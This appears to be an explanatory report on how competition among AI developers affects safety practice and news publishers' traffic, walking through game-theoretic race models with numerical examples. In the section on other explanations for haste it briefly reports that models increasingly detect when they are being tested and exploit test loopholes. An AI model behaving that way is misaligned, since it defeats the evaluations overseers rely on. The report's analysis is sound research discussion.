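# Competition between AI developers and its effects on safety practice and news publishers

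## The race to release AI, and the two kinds of harm it is said to cause

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. A small group of companies builds the most capable versions, and since late 2022 they have released new models at short intervals, each trying to match or overtake the others. Critics make two complaints about this race. The first is that companies in a hurry test less, disclose less and release systems they would otherwise have held back. The second is that AI systems answer questions using the work of news publishers, which gives readers less reason to visit the publishers' sites. Both complaints depend on the claim that companies cause these harms because they fear their rivals.

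### Who competes, and for what

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of Grok, compete with them. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have published the weights (the numerical settings) of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Google also runs the dominant search engine. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, runs the rival engine Bing, and ChatGPT now also searches the web.

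AI developers compete most visibly for users. In December 2026 ChatGPT was still the most used assistant, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), while Gemini and Claude were gaining quickly and Grok had largely stalled, though the available figures don't all measure the same thing. Revenue has changed faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so it had overtaken the larger OpenAI in about a year and a half.

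AI companies also compete for investors and staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not have the appetite for two such offerings at once. Anthropic began in 2021 with a group of researchers who had left OpenAI. The hope of a lasting lead drives all of this competition. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) write that the first company to reach a key capability might win market share, the best researchers and data, and the power to set industry standards. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, staff, investment or leadership that a company expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals.

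OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within four months, Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public, Anthropic released Claude, and OpenAI released GPT-4. In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on its search results pages in the United States. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. Coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, became useful late that year, and revenue surged. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion just before it filed to go public in June 2026, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, but the company went public in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described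 the share offering as the biggest ever. He put Anthropic's revenue run rate at $81 billion by then, and said OpenAI was heading for about $70 billion and preparing its own offering for 2027.

### Why rivalry might make companies less careful

The worry predates ChatGPT. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) while all three worked at OpenAI. The company endorsed it in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), warning that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety. Askell and her co-authors treat this as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better by not cooperating.

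An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Two firms share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each takes 50. If one hurries while the other goes on testing, the first takes 80 and the second takes 20. Each firm that hurries also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would damage both firms through lost trust and new restrictions. In this example, every firm that hurries adds 20 to each firm's expected losses from an accident.

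| | Firm B is cautious | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is cautious** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **Firm A hurries** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B is cautious, A gets 60 by hurrying and 50 by waiting. If B hurries, A gets 10 by hurrying and nothing by waiting. Either way, A is 10 better off hurrying, because it gains 30 from the extra market and loses only 20 to the extra risk. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and each gets 10, when each could have had 50 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

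Real firms choose how much to spend on safety practice (testing, safeguards, disclosure, delay, refusal to release), so the process can repeat. When one firm trims its testing and moves up the ranking, the others trim theirs to recover their places. The ranking ends roughly where it began, but every firm is less careful. Askell and colleagues think this race to the bottom could in principle continue until winning was worth almost nothing to the winner.

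The argument needs four premises, and each of them can fail separately.

The argument assumes that safety work takes time, since researchers and computers testing the current model are not building the next one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a common term for this lost time, the "alignment tax". Safety work can still contribute to speed, as long as it contributes less than the alternatives. Where customers want a reliable product, some safety work brings in enough business to make up for the delay, and the conflict disappears. In the example, if caution took no time, a firm that skipped it would win no extra customers and would drop from 50 to 30.

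Firms have reason to rush only if being first brings a large enough advantage, and Askell and colleagues doubted that it does. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and enter a market with clearer rules. Some business scholars hold that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If haste won only 60 of the market instead of 80, it would gain a firm 10 and cost it 20, and both firms would stay cautious. Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI suggests that early leads in AI are not secure, but an insecure lead also gives the leader a strong reason to keep racing.

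Rivals must also be unwilling to wait. In the example, A hurries even if it is certain that B will be cautious, so trust alone would not get both firms to wait. But if A knew that B would match any acceleration at once, A would be choosing between 50 for waiting and 10 for hurrying, and would wait. Formal models of AI races differ largely in whether firms can observe and respond to each other in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company gives investors before selling them shares) as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

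Finally, much of the harm has to be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose that each hurrying firm also imposes an expected loss of 60 on the public. The table omits this loss because neither firm bears it. When it is included, two cautious firms are worth 100 to the public and the firms combined, while two hurrying firms leave them 100 worse off than if neither firm existed. A law that charged each hurrying firm 15 of the 60 would be enough to make caution the better choice.

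For the largest accidents, such a charge may be impossible to collect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A catastrophe would also hit careful firms along with the careless one. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn base their model of the race on this. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that would suffer the disaster anyway may as well join the race and hope to win.

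The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) assumes that two unsafe players do better than two safe ones if no disaster occurs, giving them 2 points each per round rather than 1. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair therefore does worse than the safe pair only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Executives who believe the risk is lower face no dilemma as far as their own firms are concerned, though the public may still be harmed.

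Governments have mostly encountered the argument as one about market failure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, starts with harm to third parties. When a harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, the company that causes it has little reason to spend money preventing it. The report gives the example of an AI system that makes non-consensual intimate images possible, where the developer does not pay for the harm to the victims. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. The first problem would exist without competition, since a monopolist would also have little reason to prevent harm to third parties.

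Competition alone does not make companies careless. Drug companies race each other to market, but they do not usually cut back on safety to win. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug makers for their failures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that in AI, too, liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome, so the effect of competition has to be established case by case.

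### Copying in return for visits

The publishers' complaint starts from their older arrangement with search engines. A search engine sends out crawlers, programs that copy web pages, and builds an index from the copies. When somebody searches, the engine shows a list of links, each with a headline and a line or two of text. Visits that reach a site through a link on another service are called referral traffic, and publishers earn money from them by showing advertisements or selling subscriptions. A publisher can ask crawlers to stay away through a file on its site called robots.txt, although compliance is voluntary. Most publishers let the search engines in because they gained more from the visits than they lost from the copying. Usually there was no contract, and no search engine promised a particular number of visits.

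An AI answer can break the exchange between publishers and search companies without either side formally ending it. The system retrieves several pages and shows a summary before the links, so a user who wanted a date, a score or the gist of a story gets it without opening them. A search after which the user opens none of the results is called a zero-click search. Search engines were producing these long before generative AI, by displaying weather forecasts and dictionary definitions, but a language model can do the same for questions that once required reading an article. If a summary cuts an article's visits from 100 to 50 over the same 1,000 searches, the publisher's income from those searches falls by half, while the search company still has its copy of the article.

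AI answers do not necessarily cut off traffic to publishers, since they can include links and people may search more often if searching gets easier. But it is harder than it used to be for publishers to refuse the use of their pages. Where one crawler collects pages for both the list of links and the AI answers, a publisher cannot keep its pages out of the answers without also removing them from the links.

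So publishers bear a loss that the companies racing to release AI do not. Losing customers to a better product is not usually an injustice, but here the product that competes with the article is partly made from it. If fewer visits mean fewer reporters, the answers will eventually get worse too, and no single search company has much reason to prevent that. A company that held back its summaries to protect the press would risk losing users to a rival that offered them, and publishers would lose the visits anyway.

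### Other explanations for haste and lost readers

Competition is the cause of an AI company's haste, or of a fall in a publisher's traffic, only if the company would have acted differently had its rivals been slower or absent. The haste and the lost traffic don't establish this on their own, because at least four other factors could produce much the same behavior.

Delay is expensive even for a company with no rivals. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a safety team that asks for more testing after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity, and he advises boards to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. For Anthropic the cost would be large, because it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing and some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, as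 Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But a company may have signed such contracts to keep up with its rivals, which makes the effects of cost and competition hard to separate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to separate them in a formal model that divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: the preference for earlier income over later, the harm that a firm's haste does to others, and the contest itself, which is the only part that a firm without rivals would avoid.

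Some of what looks like carelessness may be the result of technical change. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test. A safety report might therefore be thin because testing is difficult, not because the developer rushed. As for the effects on publishers, even a search company with no competitors might have introduced AI answers as soon as models could write them, because users liked them.

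Government pressure can also discourage caution. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has since warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A developer that softened its rules after such an episode might be afraid of the government rather than of competitors such as OpenAI. The two fears can overlap, though, because politicians also see AI development as a race. In September, Trump wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

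The main alternative explanation for the publishers' complaint is a lack of competition in search. A search engine with no serious challenger can offer publishers worse terms because they cannot get the visits elsewhere. If that is what has happened, more competition in search would help publishers. If rivalry between AI companies pushed search engines into answering questions directly, more of that rivalry could make publishers' position worse. A remedy for one complaint can also worsen the other. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, a race with fewer firms is safer, but fewer firms would also leave publishers with fewer buyers to bargain with.

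## Models in which each firm chooses its safety once

In the previous section's two-firm example, each firm could choose only caution or haste. Researchers who model the AI race usually let firms choose how careful to be, then vary the number of firms, the gaps between them and how much each one minds losing. In the simplest models, each firm chooses its level of safety once, for the whole race. The results follow mathematically from the assumptions, so most of the disagreement is about whether the assumptions fit AI companies.

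### A leader and a follower

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how fast it could go without precautions. Each then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

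Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

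Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s, where s is the chance that the leader's AI works and 1 − e is the value to the follower of a rival's success. The follower therefore gains by undercutting whenever s − D is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e. So D/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, and choosing less would add risk with no benefit. When D/e is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

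With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To draw level, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would leave it a 0.2 chance of success. That is worth no more to it than staying behind, which gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2.

If both teams start at complete safety, the follower would get 0.5 by accepting defeat, but it can get almost 0.8 by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to regain the lead, the follower cuts again, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. The leader still wins, but its expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2.

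Safety in this model depends on the distance between the teams. A lead of 0.4 would have allowed a safety of 0.8, and a tie allows none. This result counts against the hope that the economist Tyler Cowen expresses in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), that the leading companies will roughly tie for first place in a highly competitive market. Cowen also reports, from a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with super-powerful AI. High enmity and a near-tie are the worst combination that Armstrong and colleagues consider. However, their model includes only who wins and whether the AI works, so it omits reasons to want a tie, such as keeping one company from becoming too powerful.

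### More teams, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. The wider the range, the more the winner depends on talent and resources rather than on who cuts corners. When all capabilities are public, adding teams leaves the leader less room for caution because it shrinks the average gap between the top two, from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.

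Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', but for a different reason. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added risk matters to the team only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a tenth of the time with ten. Each team therefore gives less weight to that risk when it has more rivals.

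The authors also work out a case in which each team knows only its own capability. For an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Range 0 to 0.5, two teams | Range 0 to 0.5, five teams | Range 0 to 6, two teams | Range 0 to 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 86% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8% | 19% |

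Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In the 2013 model, ignorance of capabilities is always the safest condition, which surprised its authors and would be an argument for keeping progress secret. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager in which revealing capabilities usually reduces the risk. The exception is a fierce race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Because these two similar models disagree, the 2013 result is weak support for secrecy. The finding that adding competitors increases the danger has stronger support, since two later groups of modellers reached it in different ways.

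### Racing for a prize that may not be worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the firm's AGI.

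In this model, the industry's total resources stay fixed and are split among more and more firms. Total speed rises, and so does the risk of catastrophe once somebody reaches AGI, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Much as with the uninformed teams above, a firm's safety spending affects the world only if that firm gets there first, and in a field of ten equal firms it usually doesn't. Because the industry has no more resources than before, the extra danger comes from rivalry alone. In practice, new AI companies also bring in new investment, so the effects of rivalry and added resources are mixed together.

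In the model, firms race if there are enough of them in the market, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and otherwise the firm that built AGI gains 100. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because it would expect to gain 70 and lose 90. But if a rival is going ahead regardless, the firm expects to lose 90 whether or not it joins the race, and joining with an even chance of winning adds an expected gain of 35.

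The expected loss of 90 is the same whether the firm joins or not, so it does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* builds a model on this point, in which even a much larger catastrophe would not deter any firm from joining. The result holds only if a firm's own conduct cannot change the odds of catastrophe. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, a firm can change those odds, which is why the follower eventually stops undercutting the leader on safety.

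According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, the model helps explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in development. That may be right, but Cowen explains the same conduct by suggesting that each executive sincerely thinks the world is better off if his own company wins. An executive who believes this would race even if he expected AGI to go well, so we cannot tell from the warnings and the spending which explanation is right.

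In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. The risk falls when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed, and rises when there are many. The effect reverses at the same number of firms at which AGI stops being worth having. Because a tax on AI chips would reduce firms' resources, it could make a concentrated industry less careful. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

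Jensen and colleagues find a different condition under which much the same policy would help. In their model, firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and a more capable system may be harder to make safe. Suppose that four times the computing doubles a firm's performance and would also, if performance stayed the same, double its odds of avoiding disaster. The extra computing makes the firm safer overall if doubling performance lowers those odds by a factor of less than two, and more dangerous if the factor is more than two. In the second case, making computing more expensive would improve safety. They checked this numerically for many sets of values but did not prove it in general. Nobody has a good measurement of that factor for the most capable AI systems, so the model can't be used to determine whether cheap chips are good or bad for safety today.

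### Promises and public projects

UChicago Harris also reports that a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals should then slow down too. Such a commitment can work when firms choose how careful to be from a range of levels, but it would have failed in the earlier two-firm example, where each firm did better by hurrying, whatever its rival did.

In the example race between the leader and the follower, only the follower has a reason to make such a promise of restraint, although the leader's restraint would do the most good. Suppose the follower binds itself to a safety of 0.6. The leader can then raise its own safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and still win, and the follower's expected payoff doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If the leader binds itself to 0.6 instead, the follower cuts its safety to just under 0.4 and wins, and the leader's payoff falls by half.

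A publicly funded project that puts safety first adds a committed firm to the race. In this model, each ordinary entrant adds danger because it cuts safety to win, but the public project does not cut its own. If it reaches AGI first, the result is safer, and until then its caution encourages private firms to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such a project helps in some environments.

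A subsidized firm would probably have to be very committed to safety for the subsidy to make the race safer. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a firm much more worried about safety than its competitors usually makes the race safer, while subsidizing one that is only somewhat more worried often makes it more dangerous. One reason is that the unsubsidized rival takes less care in order to keep up. They note that an organisation that cared only about safety would escape this problem. A national laboratory ordered both to be careful and to beat another country would still face it.

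### When regulation helps and when it harms

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues ask when a government should step in. In their model, developers race through a series of steps toward a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well, so a strategy can spread even if nobody has calculated that it is best. A later laboratory experiment put people in a version of this race.

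In the main example, an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If every developer is unsafe, they all reach the prize in two-thirds of the time, which makes it worth 1.5 times as much per round. They are then better off than if all were safe, as long as the risk of a setback is below 33 percent. But unsafe conduct keeps spreading until the risk passes 78 percent, when caution becomes the norm. This is because an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two kinds of rival, the unsafe developer collects three times as much prize and collects it 1.5 times as fast.

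Regulation is useful between 33 and 78 percent, where developers behave unsafely although they would all be better off if none did. Above 78 percent, they are careful without regulation. Below 33 percent, enforcing caution would slow them down for too little benefit. These boundaries depend heavily on how much faster carelessness makes a developer. If it made a developer only 10 percent faster, the range calculated from the formulas would be 9 to 70 percent. In a race with more than two teams, the range extends upward and developers are no longer careful voluntarily at any level, because a larger group is more likely to contain one unsafe member, who then wins.

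When the prize is far off and developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, most of them are cautious even without rules. If the risk is also low, they would do better on average by taking more chances, and strict monitoring leaves them worse off.

These warnings about regulation depend heavily on how Han and colleagues measure social welfare, which is by the average payoff of the developers. In one version of the model, the racers share the damage from a setback, but this does not change the boundaries in the short race. The measure always leaves out people outside the race. If each unsafe developer also imposed a loss on the public, as in the previous section's example, regulation would be worthwhile at risks well below 33 percent.

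The model also assumes a regulator who has authority over every developer in the race, which real regulators usually lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments also face a trade-off between advancing their country's AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, especially if they think other countries are not adopting similar ones.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

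In all these race models, a careful competitor gives up speed. That is clearly true of testing that delays a release, but less clearly true of safety research that uses computing power. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that an AI company also uses its computers to serve customers, and can take computing for safety research from that use without delaying any new capability. The company would still face competitive pressure, since customers who get slower or scarcer service may go to a rival.

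How much the winner takes is harder to settle. Armstrong and colleagues include this in enmity, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that the result is sensitive to it. In their model, all firms promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profit from AI. If each firm pledges half and regards a donation to good causes as 20 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity in the earlier example falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the chance of disaster drops from 60 to 28 percent. Both teams expect to be better off, even after the donation. Holding the winner to its word would be difficult, because a company with that much money might be able to obstruct the courts.

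A firm's incentive to cut safety also depends on how the winner is determined. When the highest score is certain to win, a tiny cut in safety can change the result. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each firm's probability of winning equals its share of the total performance, so a small cut raises its chance of winning only slightly. This may be closer to a business in which nobody can be sure which research will succeed. But the losers in this model also get nothing, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all earn large revenues at the same time.

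Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare when competing firms deploy a risky AI system with when firms maximising their joint profit would. A strong advantage to moving first leads competitors to deploy too early. But if a firm can tolerate coming second, it may hold back to learn from what happens to its rivals' systems, and competition then produces too little deployment. They find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are closely correlated.

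Finally, in most of these models a firm gains nothing from safety except a lower chance of disaster. Jensen and colleagues allow for a market in which only safe products do well, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unreliable. AI companies' customers also want systems that don't leak their data or delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else. The market can therefore reward safety that protects customers while competition reduces safety that protects other people, and a single number for safety cannot represent both.

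## Models in which firms watch each other and can slow down

In the previous section's models, each firm makes one decision for the whole race. But AI companies revise their plans every few months and see much of what their rivals release, so a company can also go slowly as long as its rival does and speed up if the rival speeds up. In 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia worked out when this strategy can slow down firms that care only about profit.

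### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose their speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or institutions' readiness for more capable AI, rises at a constant rate, g, that is slower than a racing firm's speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and a pause does not remove the risk until the threshold has caught up.

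Suppose that a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year while the threshold rises by half a unit (g = 0.5). Each unit a firm gains raises its own profit by 9 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent, so each firm's profit grows by 4 percent when both gain one unit. The firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Both start exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. A hazard of 0.03 means roughly a 3 percent chance of disaster each year.

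If both firms keep level with the threshold forever, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 2 percent a year without risk, and each firm's future is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5, times its current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow by 4 percent a year until disaster strikes, and each firm's future is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + hazard) times its current annual profit.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing forever | Value of racing forever | What can last |
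|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.03 | 12.5 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 9.1 | Only pacing |

The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.02, and above that both firms would be better off pacing. But neither firm controls the other, so to predict when they will stop racing we need to find the equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own.

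Pacing becomes an equilibrium when the hazard reaches (1 − g) times the growth from joint progress, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Pacing also becomes more valuable than racing at this point. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g) times the growth from a firm's own progress, which is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. Between 0.02 and 0.045, the firms may either pace or race.

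Racing lasts so long because a firm that is slightly ahead can lose more by slowing down alone than it gains in safety. If its rival will race whatever happens, a year at the safe pace spares the leader that year's 3 percent hazard but leaves it half a unit less advanced than it would have been, which reduces its later profit by 4.5 percent. The loss is larger than the hazard avoided, so the leader does better by racing. If the rival slows down too, the leader recovers 2.5 percent, and slowing down becomes worthwhile because the net loss of 2 percent is smaller than the hazard.

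In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, each firm did better by hurrying, whatever the other did. Here, in the middle range, each firm wants to do what the other does. Two firms can be stuck in a race that both would rather leave, and they need a reason to expect restraint from each other. One such reason is a threat that if either firm departs from the agreed path of pacing, both will race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this range the threat is credible and enough to sustain pacing.

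Faster safety research lets firms that keep level with the threshold grow faster, so they give up less growth by holding back. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.008 and 0.018. However, if the hazard starts at zero and increases with distance from the threshold, firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as AI, as long as the hazard increases slowly enough.

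The outcome also depends on where the firms start. Two equally advanced firms that are already above the safety threshold must pause until it catches up, losing growth while the danger continues. By the paper's formulas, the firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about 2.6 years at a hazard of 0.03, and almost six years at a hazard of 0.05. If safety would take longer to catch up, they would keep racing, even with strategies that would have kept them safe had they started below the threshold.

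The model's biggest simplification is that both firms know where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and a firm that thinks it is below the threshold would have no reason to slow down. The threshold also rises by itself, so the model can't represent a firm that neglects safety research. On the other hand, the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of the harm to society.

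### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies often use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create risk. A firm that abandons the safe pace can therefore build a lead for the length of the lag before the rival responds.

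The amount of secrecy that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. In the example above, the formula gives a maximum lag of about six years at a hazard of 0.03 but only one year at 0.022. Below 0.02, pacing fails however short the lag is. At 0.045 or more, it survives any lag, because a firm then prefers the safe pace even if its rival has sped up. So if companies keep models to themselves for months rather than years, secrecy threatens pacing mainly when the hazard is barely high enough to justify it.

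Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest outside evaluators who work inside the companies, such as staff from METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI models.

### When stopping is final

The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) assumes that two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. In the model, developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and they can keep earning money from what they have built.

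If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop at the point where a firm would gain nothing by going on even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. With the same effects on profit as before, and a hazard that rises as the technology advances, both firms would stop when the hazard reached 9 percent a year, as would a firm without a serious rival. Two firms that could sign a binding agreement would stop at 4 percent, because they would take into account the profit that each one's progress takes from the other.

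The ceiling is weaker when firms take time to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and is still exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. With shorter delays, each firm still prefers to stop second, so the firms overshoot the ceiling, on average by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

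Trust matters more than speed of detection. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, and that its rival knows only how likely this is. In their numerical example, disaster comes after a year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times current annual profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7 times.

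Suppose it takes two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. Their formulas then give these results:

- If each firm sees less than a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, both race forever and disaster is certain.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop at once or race forever.
- Above 17 percent, stopping at once remains possible and endless racing becomes unlikely. At 50 percent, two rational firms have at most a 4 percent chance of racing forever.

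The firms need little trust in each other here because the hazard in the example is so high. If it were 0.6 a year instead of 1, each firm would have to believe there was at least a 38 percent chance that its rival was rational, or they would certainly race forever. "Rational" also has a narrow meaning here. A chief executive who sincerely put the risk near zero would not be irrational, but would keep racing after a rival had stopped, just like the type that never stops. Part of the trust these firms need is therefore agreement about how large the danger is.

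Faster detection can make the outcome worse. For example, when each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, they may still stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because detection is fast enough that each firm is tempted to wait and see whether its rival stops, and neither is willing to stop first. Below seven months, a rational rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is worthwhile.

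Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling would no longer apply if firms could restart development. Threats to resume could then sustain a race past the ceiling, though they could also persuade firms to stop earlier. The danger might also persist after development ends, without any safety research to reduce it. In that case, higher risk prolongs the race because the firms have less of a future to protect.

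### Deploying at a loss

In most of these results, greater danger makes restraint easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion about the last step of the race, when two rivals can both deploy AGI and the first to do so takes the prize.

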